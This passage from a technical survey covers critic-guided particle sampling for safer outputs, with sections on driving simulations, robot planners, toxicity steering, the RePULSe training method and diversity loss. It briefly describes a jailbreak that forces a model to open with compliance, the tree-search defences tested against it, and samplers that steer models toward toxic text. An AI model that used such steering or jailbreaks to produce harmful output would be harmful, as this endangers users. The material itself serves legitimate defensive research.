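The MFD figures are weaker evidence of diversity than they look, because five identical trajectories and one outlier can score as well as six different ones. Ścibior and colleagues use the measure mainly to detect a model that has collapsed onto a single prediction. The six samples also come from six independent runs of the sampler, so the MFD would not show whether all five particles within a run descended from one ancestor.

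The table has no error bars, and the lowest rates correspond to about one collision in 1,200 to 1,500 runs, so the exact percentage reductions are uncertain. The methods rank in the same order at all four locations, which makes it less likely that the ranking is due to chance.

### How far simple retrying goes

Rejection sampling was the second-best method at all four locations, ahead of the planner of Piche and colleagues. It achieved 83% of CriticSMC's reduction in collision rate at the intersection, 87% at the American roundabout and 73% at the German one, without losing realism. With only five particles and one action each, selecting particles during the run worked less well than rerunning the whole simulation.

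At the merge, rejection sampling reduced the collision rate by only half as much as CriticSMC did. If every run there had the same 2.52% risk of collision, five tries would all fail about once in 100 million cases. The measured rate was 1.76%, so the failures must cluster in a few hard scenes.

To estimate roughly how hard those scenes are, suppose a few scenes have the same collision risk $q$ on every try and the rest have none. Allowing five tries instead of one then multiplies the collision rate by $q^4$. This implies a risk of about 91% per try in 2.8% of the scenes at the merge, and about 71% per try in 1.2% of the scenes at the intersection.

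Under the model, a limit of five tries also seems too low for a fair comparison. Most scenes need only one try, so rejection sampling would simulate about 1.1 runs per output at the merge, while CriticSMC always simulates five. Raising the limit to fifty would bring the average to only about 1.3 runs, with a predicted collision rate of 0.03%. The true rate would probably be higher, because some scenes must be harder than the model assumes. In the toy world, even a thousand tries barely helped. Lioutas and colleagues didn't test a higher limit in the driving simulator, so their results don't show whether CriticSMC would beat rejection sampling with more tries there.

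### What the simulator leaves out

Because the other cars replay their recorded movements, the test can count collisions that wouldn't happen on a real road. If the generated car brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would slow down. Replay also makes planning easier because the planner has the other cars' exact future movements.

The test also ends after three seconds, so a car that would hit something half a second later counts as safe. These limits matter a great deal for any claim about driving a car, but less for populating a simulator with realistic, mostly collision-free traffic, which is the immediate use Lioutas and colleagues have in mind.

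### Control without looking ahead

The online-control test used the single-particle form of CriticSMC, again with 128 candidates per step.

| Location | Generator | CriticSMC, one particle | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 2.52% | 1.38% | 3.90% |
| Intersection | 0.87% | 0.29% | 2.70% |
| US roundabout | 0.58% | 0.18% | 4.50% |
| German roundabout | 0.58% | 0.23% | 6.40% |

The collision rate fell by 45% at the merge and by 60% to 69% at the other locations, where it was still about three times the five-particle planner's rate. The displacement error was 2% to 21% higher than the generator's, and MFD stayed within 6% of the generator's.

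Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy from scratch. That policy collided more often than the unmodified generator at every location, and its displacement error ranged from 1.15 to 4.11 metres. Its MFD was zero only because Lioutas and colleagues reported its single most likely action. They had tried three reward designs, each with three learning-rate schedules, and kept the version with the fewest collisions.

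They call this result unsurprising because the generator already drives well, while soft actor-critic had to learn everything from rewards. Soft actor-critic trained for at least 150,000 simulator steps, which is few for a policy that learns from images. Fine-tuning the generator itself to avoid collisions would have been a more informative baseline.

### Robot planners from 2026

Newer work applies similar ideas to diffusion and flow models, which generate a robot's next movements by gradually turning noise into a plan. The robot usually executes the first part of the plan and then plans again. *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) keeps a population of plans from one decision to the next. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) combines resampling with gradients. *MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) avoids resampling so that it preserves different solutions. *Certify,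 Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) presents CAST, a method that checks a few samples against a safety rule and executes one of them.

| Work | Safety score | Other learned score | How it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simsir and colleagues | known constraint function | none | resamples a population |
| Sirigiri and colleagues | known, differentiable collision function | none | resamples a population that gradients also steer |
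| Bodmer and colleagues | known cost functions | fitted model of what typical outputs look like | reweights finished plans and returns one |
| Moroncelli and Roveda | known safety condition | critic for task success | picks one of eight samples |

Unlike CriticSMC, none of the four uses a learned safety critic to resample a population in its main version. Their results show how well selection can work when the safety score is known, so they can't show how much a critic's errors about safety would worsen outcomes.

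### Keeping plans that were hard to find

P3 imposes constraints that the generator was not trained on, such as new forbidden regions. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished plans and lowers the weight of those that break a constraint. It resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the population. After the robot moves, P3 shifts every plan forward one step, adds some noise back and denoises again.

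Simsir and colleagues compared fresh and kept populations, each with and without resampling. The table gives the share of trials that reached the goal without any violation.

| | Cluttered corridor | Narrow maze | Blocked maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh plans, pick the best | 34% | 51% | 1% |
| Fresh plans, resample | 48% | 51% | 0% |
| Kept plans, pick the best | 87% | 56% | 20% |
| Kept plans, resample (P3) | 99% | 85% | 21% |

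In the cluttered corridor, most of the improvement came from keeping the plans. In the narrow maze, keeping them helped much only when combined with resampling. Keeping plans has a clear advantage when a safe route is rare. If the generator takes that route in 1% of its plans, a planner needs 69 fresh samples for an even chance of finding it at least once. A planner that keeps its plans from one decision to the next only has to retain the route once it is found, rather than find it again each time.

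The benefit was much smaller on easier tasks. In the three other obstacle layouts, P3 and fresh resampling differed by at most 3 percentage points. With four plans each on a simulated four-legged robot, P3 succeeded in 62% of trials and fresh resampling in 53%, but with 32 plans the two were almost equal. Methods that correct a single plan did better than P3 in the narrow maze. One of them reached 98%, although it took 467 milliseconds per decision, compared with 93 for P3.

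P3's output doesn't follow the target distribution defined earlier. Each denoising step multiplies in another penalty without dividing out the previous one, and Simsir and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't equivalent to weighting only the finished plans. P3 then executes the plan with the smallest violation. This approach suits a robot that needs one feasible plan, but it may change the relative frequencies of safe routes.

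Garrett and colleagues isolate the effect of resampling in a simple two-dimensional driving task with known costs. Adding resampling to one of their planners cut its collision rate from 12% to 3%. On longer routes, a different planner, run without resampling, ended closest to the goal but collided on 98% of maps, so progress towards the goal would have been a misleading measure of quality.

### Obstacles that gradients handle badly

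BayesFP moves each particle along the gradient of a collision cost, then uses weights to correct for the change this makes to the distribution. Its closest baseline uses the gradient without the weights, so comparing the two indicates what selection adds.

With a simple cylindrical obstacle, selection reduced collisions only slightly compared with the gradient method. On a can-moving task, the unmodified policy collided in 30% of runs, the gradient method in 2%, and BayesFP in none. All three completed the task in 96% of runs. With a V-shaped obstacle, the policy collided in 48% of runs, the gradient method in 43%, and BayesFP in 14%.

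On a task where two robot arms pass an object, the gradient method and BayesFP both reduced collisions from 94% to 4%, but the gradient method completed the task in 38% of runs and BayesFP in 56%. Sirigiri and colleagues explain that gradients often push the arms to opposite sides of the obstacle, which makes the handover impossible. BayesFP weights the motion of both arms together, so it can favour samples in which the arms stay on the same side.

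These success rates do not measure safety, because a run can count as successful even if it includes a collision. In one task with a real robot arm, the arm completed every run under the unmodified policy but collided in 98% of them. With BayesFP, it still completed every run, and the collision rate fell to 6%.

BayesFP reduced the share of time steps in collision for a general-purpose robot policy on three of four unfamiliar simulated tasks, in one case from 20.2% to 17.9%. On the fourth task, taking mugs off a shelf, the share rose from 1.1% to 9.9%. The unmodified policy never completed that task, while BayesFP completed it in 10% of runs. Perhaps the original policy rarely got close enough to the shelf to hit anything.

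### When resampling loses alternatives

Resampling can discard a good route before the plan is finished, so MOSAIC instead denoises every candidate completely before scoring it. It then groups similar plans and adjusts each group's random inputs separately, so that it doesn't average a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right. After several rounds, it returns the valid plan with the best score.

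In a two-dimensional navigation test, the unmodified generator found a safe path in 14% of runs. The method of Singhal and colleagues, which resamples half-denoised plans based on how they are predicted to turn out, raised this to 91%, but only 56% of its solutions were distinct. MOSAIC succeeded less often, in 81% of runs, but more than 99% of its solutions were distinct.

The order reversed on harder tasks, where MOSAIC did better than resampling. When a robot arm had to plan around new obstacles, MOSAIC succeeded in 87% of trials and resampling in 51%, only slightly above the generator's 47%. When two independently trained arms had to move a box together, MOSAIC succeeded in 79% of trials and resampling in 24%. Bodmer and colleagues suggest that predictions from half-denoised plans don't reliably show whether a whole movement will work. A critic trained to account for the range of possible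 endings might reduce this problem, but they didn't test one.

MOSAIC also penalises plans that look unlike the generator's training data. In the navigation test, the maze walls were part of that data, but the cost function covered only the newly added obstacles. The extra penalty reduced the share of plans that hit a wall from 23% to 4%. A safety score that covers only new hazards can thus push a generator into old hazards it had learned to avoid. MOSAIC's main disadvantage is that it takes about twice as long as comparable sampling methods.

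### Separating the safety check from the critic

CAST draws eight short action sequences from a diffusion policy and discards any that fail a known safety condition. The condition covers the sequence and a short stopping manoeuvre after it. A learned critic ranks the remaining sequences by expected task success, and the robot executes the highest-ranked one. If none passes, a conventional safety filter edits one of the sequences, or the robot executes the stopping manoeuvre.

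Moroncelli and Roveda tested CAST on a simulated can-moving task under five new constraints. The unmodified policy violated a constraint in up to 73.5% of episodes. The conventional filter reduced violations to at most 2.5% of episodes and completed the task safely in 37% to 61%. CAST reduced violations to at most 0.5% and completed the task safely in 70% to 89%. Choosing a permitted sequence without the critic did about as well as the filter, so nearly all of CAST's gain in task success over the filter came from the critic.

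If the robot and the hazard move as predicted, the critic's mistakes can't make a permitted step unsafe. They can still make the robot fail its task, especially when there are many options. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32 lowered safe task success by 10 percentage points, and in another test with 1,024 samples, safe task success fell to 14%. CAST always takes the highest-scoring option, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one that the critic overrates. CriticSMC improved with 1,024 candidates in the toy world, but it draws candidates in proportion to their exponentiated scores, so a single overrated candidate matters less.

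Checking only the next sequence can also leave a robot stuck. In one test, a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes that a wheeled robot had learned. CAST completed the task safely in 81% of episodes, but in 15% the robot stopped short of the goal because it was permitted only to brake. An extended version simulates what the policy would do next and favors sequences after which the policy would probably still have permitted actions. This version completed the task safely in 99% of episodes.

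Another version learns that prediction from logged runs. Each training label records whether the robot still had permitted actions over the next several decisions and nothing failed. The learned score therefore resembles the safety critics in the rest of this literature, although it is used to pick one sample instead of resampling a population. This version reached 95% on the wheeled robot without simulating the future at each decision. On a simulated quadrotor with no-fly zones, it reached 98%, compared with 68% for basic CAST and 44% for the filter. The filter's corrections kept the quadrotor out of the zones but crashed it in 56% of episodes. All of these tests used simulated robots, and the safety guarantee assumes that hazards don't react to the robot, whereas other drivers do react.

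## Unsafe text and images

Tests for toxic replies or violent images usually have to rely on a classifier, whereas a simulator can compute whether two cars touched.

A chatbot or image service normally returns one output per request, and the user can wait for it. The service can therefore check the finished output and generate another if it is unsafe, which a car on the road can't do. A particle sampler has to do better than this method with the same amount of computation.

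One problem in text generation is that a late token can turn a harmless sentence into a harmful one. In image generation, some models add no randomness after the starting noise, so copies of a particle would all become the same picture. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (2026) uses noise rejuvenation, which gives each copy new starting noise, chosen using the model's estimate of the finished image. The copies can then diverge, but the method no longer guarantees the correct final distribution. The paper tests how well images match their prompts and how they score on measures meant to reflect human preferences, but it doesn't test safety.

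### Reaching rare toxic text

Most researchers who have applied particle methods to harmful text have used them to generate it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, prompted the small TinyStories model with "Once upon a time, there was a" and targeted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

To judge the samplers, they bounded the target's normalising constant $Z$, which here is the probability that the model writes such a story. A sampler's estimate $\hat Z$ is correct on average, but the average of its logarithm is too low. If the sampler instead starts with one exact sample from the target and keeps a copy of it through every resampling step, the average is too high:

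$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary run}}[\ln \hat Z]\;\le\;\ln Z\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{run with an exact sample}}[\ln \hat Z]$$

The gap between the two averages is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target, one in each direction. A small gap therefore shows that the sampler produces the rare stories in roughly the right proportions.

Importance sampling from the unmodified generator usually found no qualifying story. Resampling with a trained critic closed the gap, but only with many particles. When the critic also helped choose each token, the gap closed with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, so in this test the critic helped by choosing tokens, not by selecting particles. A less accurate critic would leave the weights more uneven, and resampling might matter more.

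The bounds themselves are useful for safety. If the bounds on $\ln Z$ were −12.0 and −11.8, a developer would know that the model writes such a story about six to eight times in a million, without waiting for one to appear.

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* ran a similar test on a small text diffusion model. The model continued each of 15 neutral openings ten times while a toxicity classifier steered it. The particle methods used four particles, and best-of-N used the same number of generator passes.

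| Method | Toxic share |
|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.003 |
| Best-of-N | 0.022 |
| Plain sequential Monte Carlo | 0.25 |
| Nested | 0.39 |
| Fully adapted nested | 0.40 |

The two nested versions differ by one or two texts in a batch of 150. The gap between best-of-N and the particle methods is far larger. The paper also reports steering the model towards fluent text by rewarding low perplexity, which means that a second language model assigns the text a high probability. The nested samplers again did better than best-of-N and plain sequential Monte Carlo.

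A second classifier, not used for steering, gave lower shares of toxic text: 0.19 for the plain sampler, 0.31 for the nested one and 0.39 for the fully adapted one. With eight particles, the nested sampler's share was 0.70 by the first classifier and 0.56 by the second. Part of the difference may arise because steering favours text that the first classifier wrongly labels toxic, although the second may also have stricter criteria for labelling text toxic.

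Steering also became harder as the scored passage got longer. With eight particles, lengthening the passage from 50 to 300 tokens reduced the toxic share from 0.70 to 0.30 for the nested sampler and from 0.68 to 0.47 for the fully adapted one. Early in generation, the predicted ending of a long passage is a less reliable guide to its actual ending.

Word diversity was nearly equal across methods. The shares of distinct words and distinct word pairs were 0.29 and 0.74 for best-of-N, and 0.26 and 0.70 to 0.71 for the particle methods. The ten continuations of each opening were independent, so these figures reflect the variety a user would see across separate requests. The paper reports no figure for the unmodified generator, so the total loss of diversity from steering is unknown.

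Singhal and colleagues steered another text diffusion model, SSD-LM, towards toxicity. With eight particles and a learned reward, 29.7% of the texts were toxic according to a held-out classifier, compared with 22.6% for gradient guidance. Combining the two raised the share to 56.3%.

### Why these tests don't measure harm reduction

All these experiments measure control, meaning how well a sampler can push a generator towards outputs it rarely produces. Reducing harm is a different test because usually only a small share of the generator's outputs are harmful to begin with.

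Best-of-N did badly in the nested-sampling test because four or so complete texts rarely include a toxic one. For the same reason, it should do very well at avoiding toxic text. If every text had a 0.3% chance of being toxic, four independent texts would all be toxic less than once in ten billion attempts. The actual failure rate would be much higher, because prompts vary in risk and classifiers miss some toxic texts. Even so, the ranking of methods in a control test could easily reverse when the aim is to reduce harm.

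The number of samples needed also differs. About 150 texts per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 40% toxic texts at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a reduction from 0.3% to 0.15% takes about 16,000 per method, so a test of a few hundred texts could not show that a sampler had halved a rate that low.

The generator's own training can also make it easier to steer away from toxic output than toward it. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) steers text diffusion models by biasing their choice of tokens, without selecting particles. It suppressed toxicity more effectively than it induced it, and the paper attributes this to the models' safety training. A low harmful rate after steering may therefore be due in large part to the model itself, so a test should also report the rate without steering.

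Control tests are more relevant when safe outputs are rare. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, can make almost every reply harmful. The sampler must then find the few safe continuations, much as Zhao and colleagues' sampler had to find the few toxic ones.

### Using the reversed target in training

A sampler that can produce rare harmful outputs can also help train a model to avoid them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, a method for this. Unlike the methods discussed so far, RePULSe changes the language model itself, so the trained model generates text without particles.

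Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model happens to produce that reply. As training makes bad replies rarer, the model gets fewer chances to learn from them. RePULSe instead looks for them by sampling from a reversed target:

$$\sigma_\theta(x)\propto p_\theta(x)\,e^{-\beta r(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the current language model, $r$ is a reward model's score for reply $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The minus sign makes low-reward replies more likely. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad, with a reward of −5, and the rest have a reward of 5. With $\beta=1$, bad replies make up about 69% of the reversed target. The target changes with the model, so it keeps favouring the bad replies that the model is still most likely to give.

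A second language model, $q$, learns to imitate this target and serves as the proposal. It is trained with a version of the contrastive loss in which the critic's score is the log-ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities. Generating a reply from $q$ therefore takes only one network. RePULSe uses importance sampling without resampling. It draws several complete replies from $q$, weights each by $p_\theta(x)e^{-\beta r(x)}/q(x)$, and scales the weights to sum to one.

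Training follows the negative of this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes replies more likely if their reward is above a baseline $b$, typically the average reward, and less likely if it is below. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the probability of replies sampled from the reversed target.

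An earlier version also applied reinforcement learning to the bad replies, comparing each with the average bad reply. This failed because it taught the model to produce the least bad ones.

The toy experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt and at most two generated tokens. Replies this short allowed an exact calculation of the probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then almost stopped reducing it. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

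The main experiments used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold that captured mostly egregious cases. The experiments compared methods on their rate of bad replies and on their average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two than the standard methods at both sizes, though for the smaller model only at low rates of bad replies. It also did better than a version that used the language model as its own proposal, which suggests learning a separate proposal helped.

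RePULSe needs two sets of samples for every update, so the main comparison gave it half as many updates as the other methods. This worked when training was close to finished. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer and RePULSe fell well behind methods that had twice as many updates.

The same reward model was used to guide training and to judge which replies were bad, so both the training and the test would miss a harmful reply that it rated highly. The proposal is also hazardous because it is a language model trained to produce harmful replies. Anyone using the method at scale would need to keep that model secure. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that changing one sign can turn a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text.

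### Tree search against jailbreaks

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured harm reduction for a method that uses search instead of particle resampling. Their attack forced Llama 3 8B to begin each reply as if complying with a harmful request. The model then wrote up to 32 tokens, and a smaller safety model, Llama Guard 3 1B, provided the scores. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts when all defences had the same computation budget.

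| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| Saffron-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial replies at each step, and Monte Carlo tree search also looks ahead before choosing. Both did worse than best-of-N because they used much of the budget to score partial replies, while best-of-N scores each reply only once. On a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts, increasing the continuations that beam search explored from two to four reduced attack success from 78% to 56%, but took 2.6 times as much computation.

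Saffron-1 is a beam search with a faster scorer. One pass through the scorer's network predicts the safety score of every possible next token, as in Zhao and colleagues' proposal. The search also excludes tokens missing from the scorer's training data, because their predicted scores would be arbitrary. Saffron-1 needed roughly a third of the computation of the strongest alternative to reduce attack success to about 40%.

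Wider searches lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 83% with a single partial reply to 50% with 16 and 34% with 64. If every prompt carried the same 89.7% risk, 16 independent replies would all be harmful only 18% of the time, well below the observed 50%. Some prompts are presumably much harder than average, and the replies in a beam are less varied than independent ones because they often share their opening words.

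Like critic-guided sampling, Saffron-1 scores partial replies and drops some of them. But it always keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it has no weights and no defined target distribution. Its scorer also learned to copy Llama Guard's rating of the text so far, whereas an ideal critic predicts how the generator will continue. An opening that looks harmless but usually leads to harm could therefore keep a good score until it is too late to switch to a safer reply. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare Saffron-1 with sequential Monte Carlo, so it is unclear whether resampling with an equally fast critic would do better.

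The Saffron-1 paper also gives little evidence about whether the defence lowers the quality of replies. It shows varied example replies from Saffron-1 and contrasts them with a defence based on retraining, which opened 77% of its replies with the same refusal. It reports no comparable measure of diversity for Saffron-1. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the results don't show whether the search makes answers to ordinary prompts worse.

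### Harm rates alongside diversity

None of the particle studies above reports both a reduced rate of harmful text or images and how much diversity remains. The nested-sampling paper leaves tests on established safety benchmarks to future work.

Studies of guided decoding, which uses a critic or similar model to change token probabilities without resampling, report both toxicity and diversity. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that may lead to toxic continuations. Toxicity on this benchmark is usually the share of openings for which at least one of several continuations is toxic, so it is higher than the share of individual texts that are toxic. Diversity here is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

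| Method | Approach | Toxicity | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | unmodified | 0.254 | 0.86 | 25.57 |
| GeDi | guided decoding | 0.217 | 0.83 | 60.03 |
| FUDGE | guided decoding | 0.371 | 0.82 | 12.97 |
| DExperts | guided decoding | 0.128 | 0.84 | 32.41 |
| PPO | retraining | 0.044 | 0.84 | 14.27 |
| DPO | retraining | 0.026 | 0.78 | 21.59 |

DExperts halved the toxicity figure with little loss of diversity. PPO reduced it much further at the same level of diversity, so retraining is a hard baseline for any sampler to beat. DPO, which also retrains the model, had the lowest toxicity but also the lowest diversity. FUDGE had a higher toxicity figure than the unmodified model but a lower average worst-case toxicity score (0.302 compared with 0.385), so whether a method seems to help can depend on how toxicity is measured.

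*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces harm by changing each denoising step, so it doesn't need to select particles. It adapts a method for safe image generation and assumes that safe examples far outnumber unsafe ones. If much of what a model generates is unsafe, the paper recommends retraining.

The closest particle test for images comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*. They start from one distribution of wanted images, $p^A$, and another of unwanted images, $p^B$. Their basic target keeps an image $x$ only if

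$$p^A(x)>\gamma\,p^B(x),\qquad \gamma>1$$

and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining images unchanged. With $\gamma=2$, for example, the target keeps an image that is three times as likely under the wanted distribution as under the unwanted one, but removes an image that is only 1.5 times as likely. A larger $\gamma$ removes more unwanted images and more of the wanted images that resemble them. In practice, the sampler uses a smooth version of this cutoff and approximate weights, so it doesn't reach the target exactly.

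On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Wang and colleagues plot the share of unwanted images, meaning those from the wrong class, against image quality and measures of how well the sampler preserves the wanted distribution. One of these measures is recall, which is how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover. They report that their sampler suppresses unwanted images better than existing negative-guidance methods and distorts the wanted distribution less. A test of harmful images could use the same design, but would also need a reliable way to decide which images are harmful.

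## Measuring and limiting the loss of diversity

Safer outputs can be less varied than the generator's for three reasons. The target distribution may exclude some of what the generator produced, the critic may score a few of the safe outcomes above the others, and resampling copies some particles and drops others even when all are equally good.

The target distribution removes little variety when accidents are rare, about 0.026 nats at the merge in the driving data. Rejection sampling provides a baseline for variety because it has the same target but uses no critic and copies no samples. If a particle sampler's outputs are less varied than this baseline, the cause is the critic or the resampling. To measure the effect of resampling alone, a user can give every particle the same score and force the sampler to resample on its usual schedule.

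### Copying among equals

Suppose eight particles have equal weights, and each resampling draws eight new ones independently. Take any two of the final particles and trace them back. At each resampling, both come from the same parent with probability 1/8, so after $T$ resamplings they share an ancestor with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{T}$$

This is about 49% after 5 resamplings and 99.9% after 50. The effective sample size stays at 8 throughout, because the weights never differ.

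On average, 5.25 of the eight starting particles still have descendants after one round, and about 2.5 do after five rounds. It takes about 14 rounds on average for the whole population to descend from one starting particle.

A larger population loses its ancestors more slowly. With 50 particles and 50 resamplings, two final particles share an ancestor 64% of the time. The driving tests of Lioutas and colleagues used only 5 particles and resampled at each of 30 steps. Even if the critic had scored every car equally, two final cars would have shared an ancestor 99.9% of the time.

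### When shared ancestry matters

The diversity of the final particles depends on how much randomness remains after they separate. With equal weights, the latest common ancestor of two final particles lies $N$ resamplings back on average. For the five cars, that is half a second, so two of them would typically share the first two and a half seconds of a three-second trajectory. For a text resampled every 50 tokens, eight resamplings span 400 tokens, enough for two continuations to become quite different.

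In image generation, the early steps settle the layout and the late steps mostly add detail, so copies made late look alike. In models that add no randomness after the starting noise, copies stay identical. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, the noise-rejuvenation paper from the previous section, tested the method of Singhal and colleagues on three such models. All three scored lower with the method on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, fell from 0.718 to 0.636. The paper didn't measure variety, so the drops may also have other causes.

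If the user keeps one output per run and starts every run from scratch, the outputs have no common ancestors, so shared ancestry within a run hardly matters. But the proportions of different outputs are still wrong when the population is small, and pooling many small runs doesn't correct them.

Suppose the generator takes a cautious route and a risky route equally often, and the target gives the cautious one nine times the weight, so it should make up 90% of the outputs. With two particles, both take the cautious route a quarter of the time and both take the risky route a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of runs, the sampler picks the cautious route with probability 0.9, so it appears in only 70% of outputs overall. With eight particles the figure is 88%. Pooling a thousand two-particle runs would produce plenty of variety, but 30% of the outputs would still take the risky route.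 He, Jeha and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *CREPE* that pooling small runs of a diffusion model can improve diversity but leaves the bias of the small population in place.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ancestors | starting particles that still have descendants | how far the descendants have diverged, and whether different ancestors led to the same result |
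| Distinct outputs | finished outputs that are not identical | whether the differences matter to anyone |
| Spread of endpoints | average or largest distance between final states | how many separate routes there are; one outlier can set the largest distance |
| Variety across runs | differences between outputs of independent runs | collapse inside each run |

The number of starting particles that survive can be higher or lower than the number of distinct outputs. *KEEP THE LINEAGES ALIVE* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts for two text diffusion models, each run with 16 particles. On a set of short programming tasks, 10.4 starting particles survived in LLaDA-1.5 but produced only 5.9 distinct outputs. On mathematics problems, only 1.6 survived in Dream-7B but produced 3.5 distinct outputs, because copies of the same particle diverged after copying.

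Papers also define lineages differently. Ahmadi and colleagues count starting particles, whereas Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *VASR*, count how many particles at one step have at least one copy at the next. The second count can stay high at every step even as fewer and fewer starting particles have surviving descendants, as in the eight-particle example.

The diversity figures for the driving and toxicity tests in earlier sections all describe variety across runs.

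For a safety application, the most informative measure is often one the user defines by listing the choices that matter, such as turning left, turning right or giving way. The user then compares how often each choice occurs in the guided samples and in the generator's own safe runs. Exact conditioning on safety leaves these frequencies unchanged, so a difference larger than chance points to an error in the sampler or the critic.

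### How much variety particle methods lose

The largest published loss of diversity comes from *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026), a study of hallucination. It steered two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 mathematics problems, using scores that need no extra training, such as the model's own judgement of whether its answer is right. The particle sampler ran 100 particles and resampled every 50 tokens.

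The comparison method was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a complete answer and repeatedly tries to improve it. At each try, the model rewrites the answer from a random point onward. The new version replaces the old one with probability $\min(1, s_{\text{new}}/s_{\text{old}})$, where $s$ is the score. For example, a rewrite that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 is accepted two times in three. The experiment used 100 separate chains of ten tries each and kept the last answer from every chain.

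The particle sampler ended with 8 to 30 distinct answers per question, or 1.55 when the score was a power of the model's own probability. The Markov chains and unguided generation each gave about 100. These counts must refer to whole texts, not final answers, because the instruction-tuned model gave almost 100 distinct answers per question and got 80% of them right.

Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gap. Separate chains have no common ancestors by design, and rewriting each answer ten times requires generating several times as much text. Finished texts stay in the particle population while longer ones continue, and copies of a finished text remain identical. If 100 different finished texts had equal weights, ten more resamplings would leave only about 16 of them. The published weight formula also uses the full score of the text so far, without dividing by the score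 at the previous resampling. This is the missing-denominator error from the section on running the sampler, and it concentrates the population by itself. Cheng and colleagues describe their version as naive and don't present it as the best that particle methods can do.

The loss of diversity mattered only when the score was poor. On the instruction-tuned model, all methods had an accuracy between 80% and 82%. On the base model, unguided generation had an accuracy of 49%, while steering by the model's own judgement gave 34% with particles and 55% with Markov chains. The judgement was presumably much less reliable on half-finished solutions, and the particle sampler had already dropped the alternatives by the time the judgement could have improved.

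Madhow and colleagues varied how often the sampler resamples. They asked LLaDA for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of the reward for each correct letter. Higher rewards required a higher resampling threshold, which makes the sampler resample more often, but the finished stories then contained fewer distinct four-word sequences. They conclude that a population of $K$ particles reliably yields only one good output, or at best a few, and they count it as using $K$ times the computation of ordinary generation.

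### Resampling less often, and less randomly

The simplest remedy is to resample only when the weights are uneven. In the example with eight equal particles, a threshold of $N/2$ would never trigger resampling, so all eight starting particles would survive. This adds no computation, but it stops helping once the weights become uneven. Ahmadi and colleagues used that threshold throughout, yet with ordinary resampling on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5.2 of 16 starting particles survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with Dream-7B.

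Low-variance schemes make the number of copies of each particle less random. The most common one, systematic resampling, lays the weights end to end on a line of length $N$. It uses a single random number to place the first marker between 0 and 1, then places the others one unit apart. Each marker selects the particle whose weight it falls on.

For the four cars from the first section, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the segments end at 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.0. The first car gets three copies with probability 80% and two with probability 20%. It can no longer take all four places, which had a 24% chance of happening under independent redrawing. If the four weights were equal, each car would get exactly one copy, so none would be lost.

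With 2,000 particles on the CIFAR-10 images, Shekhar and colleagues found that systematic resampling kept about 1.5 times as many lineages per step as independent redrawing. Their full method, VASR, also carries each particle's earlier weight into the next allocation of copies, so its results don't isolate the effect of the resampling scheme. With equal numbers of network evaluations, VASR had a lower FID, a distance between generated and real images, than the method of Singhal and colleagues (0.132 versus 0.241). Its score on a separate diversity measure was only slightly higher (0.541 versus 0.517). The resampling itself takes negligible time.

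Shekhar and colleagues also offer a variant, VASR-MAX, that redirects every extra copy to the particle with the highest score. It suits a user who wants one high-scoring image, but it no longer samples from the target distribution and would amplify any error in a safety critic.

### Keeping weak lineages alive

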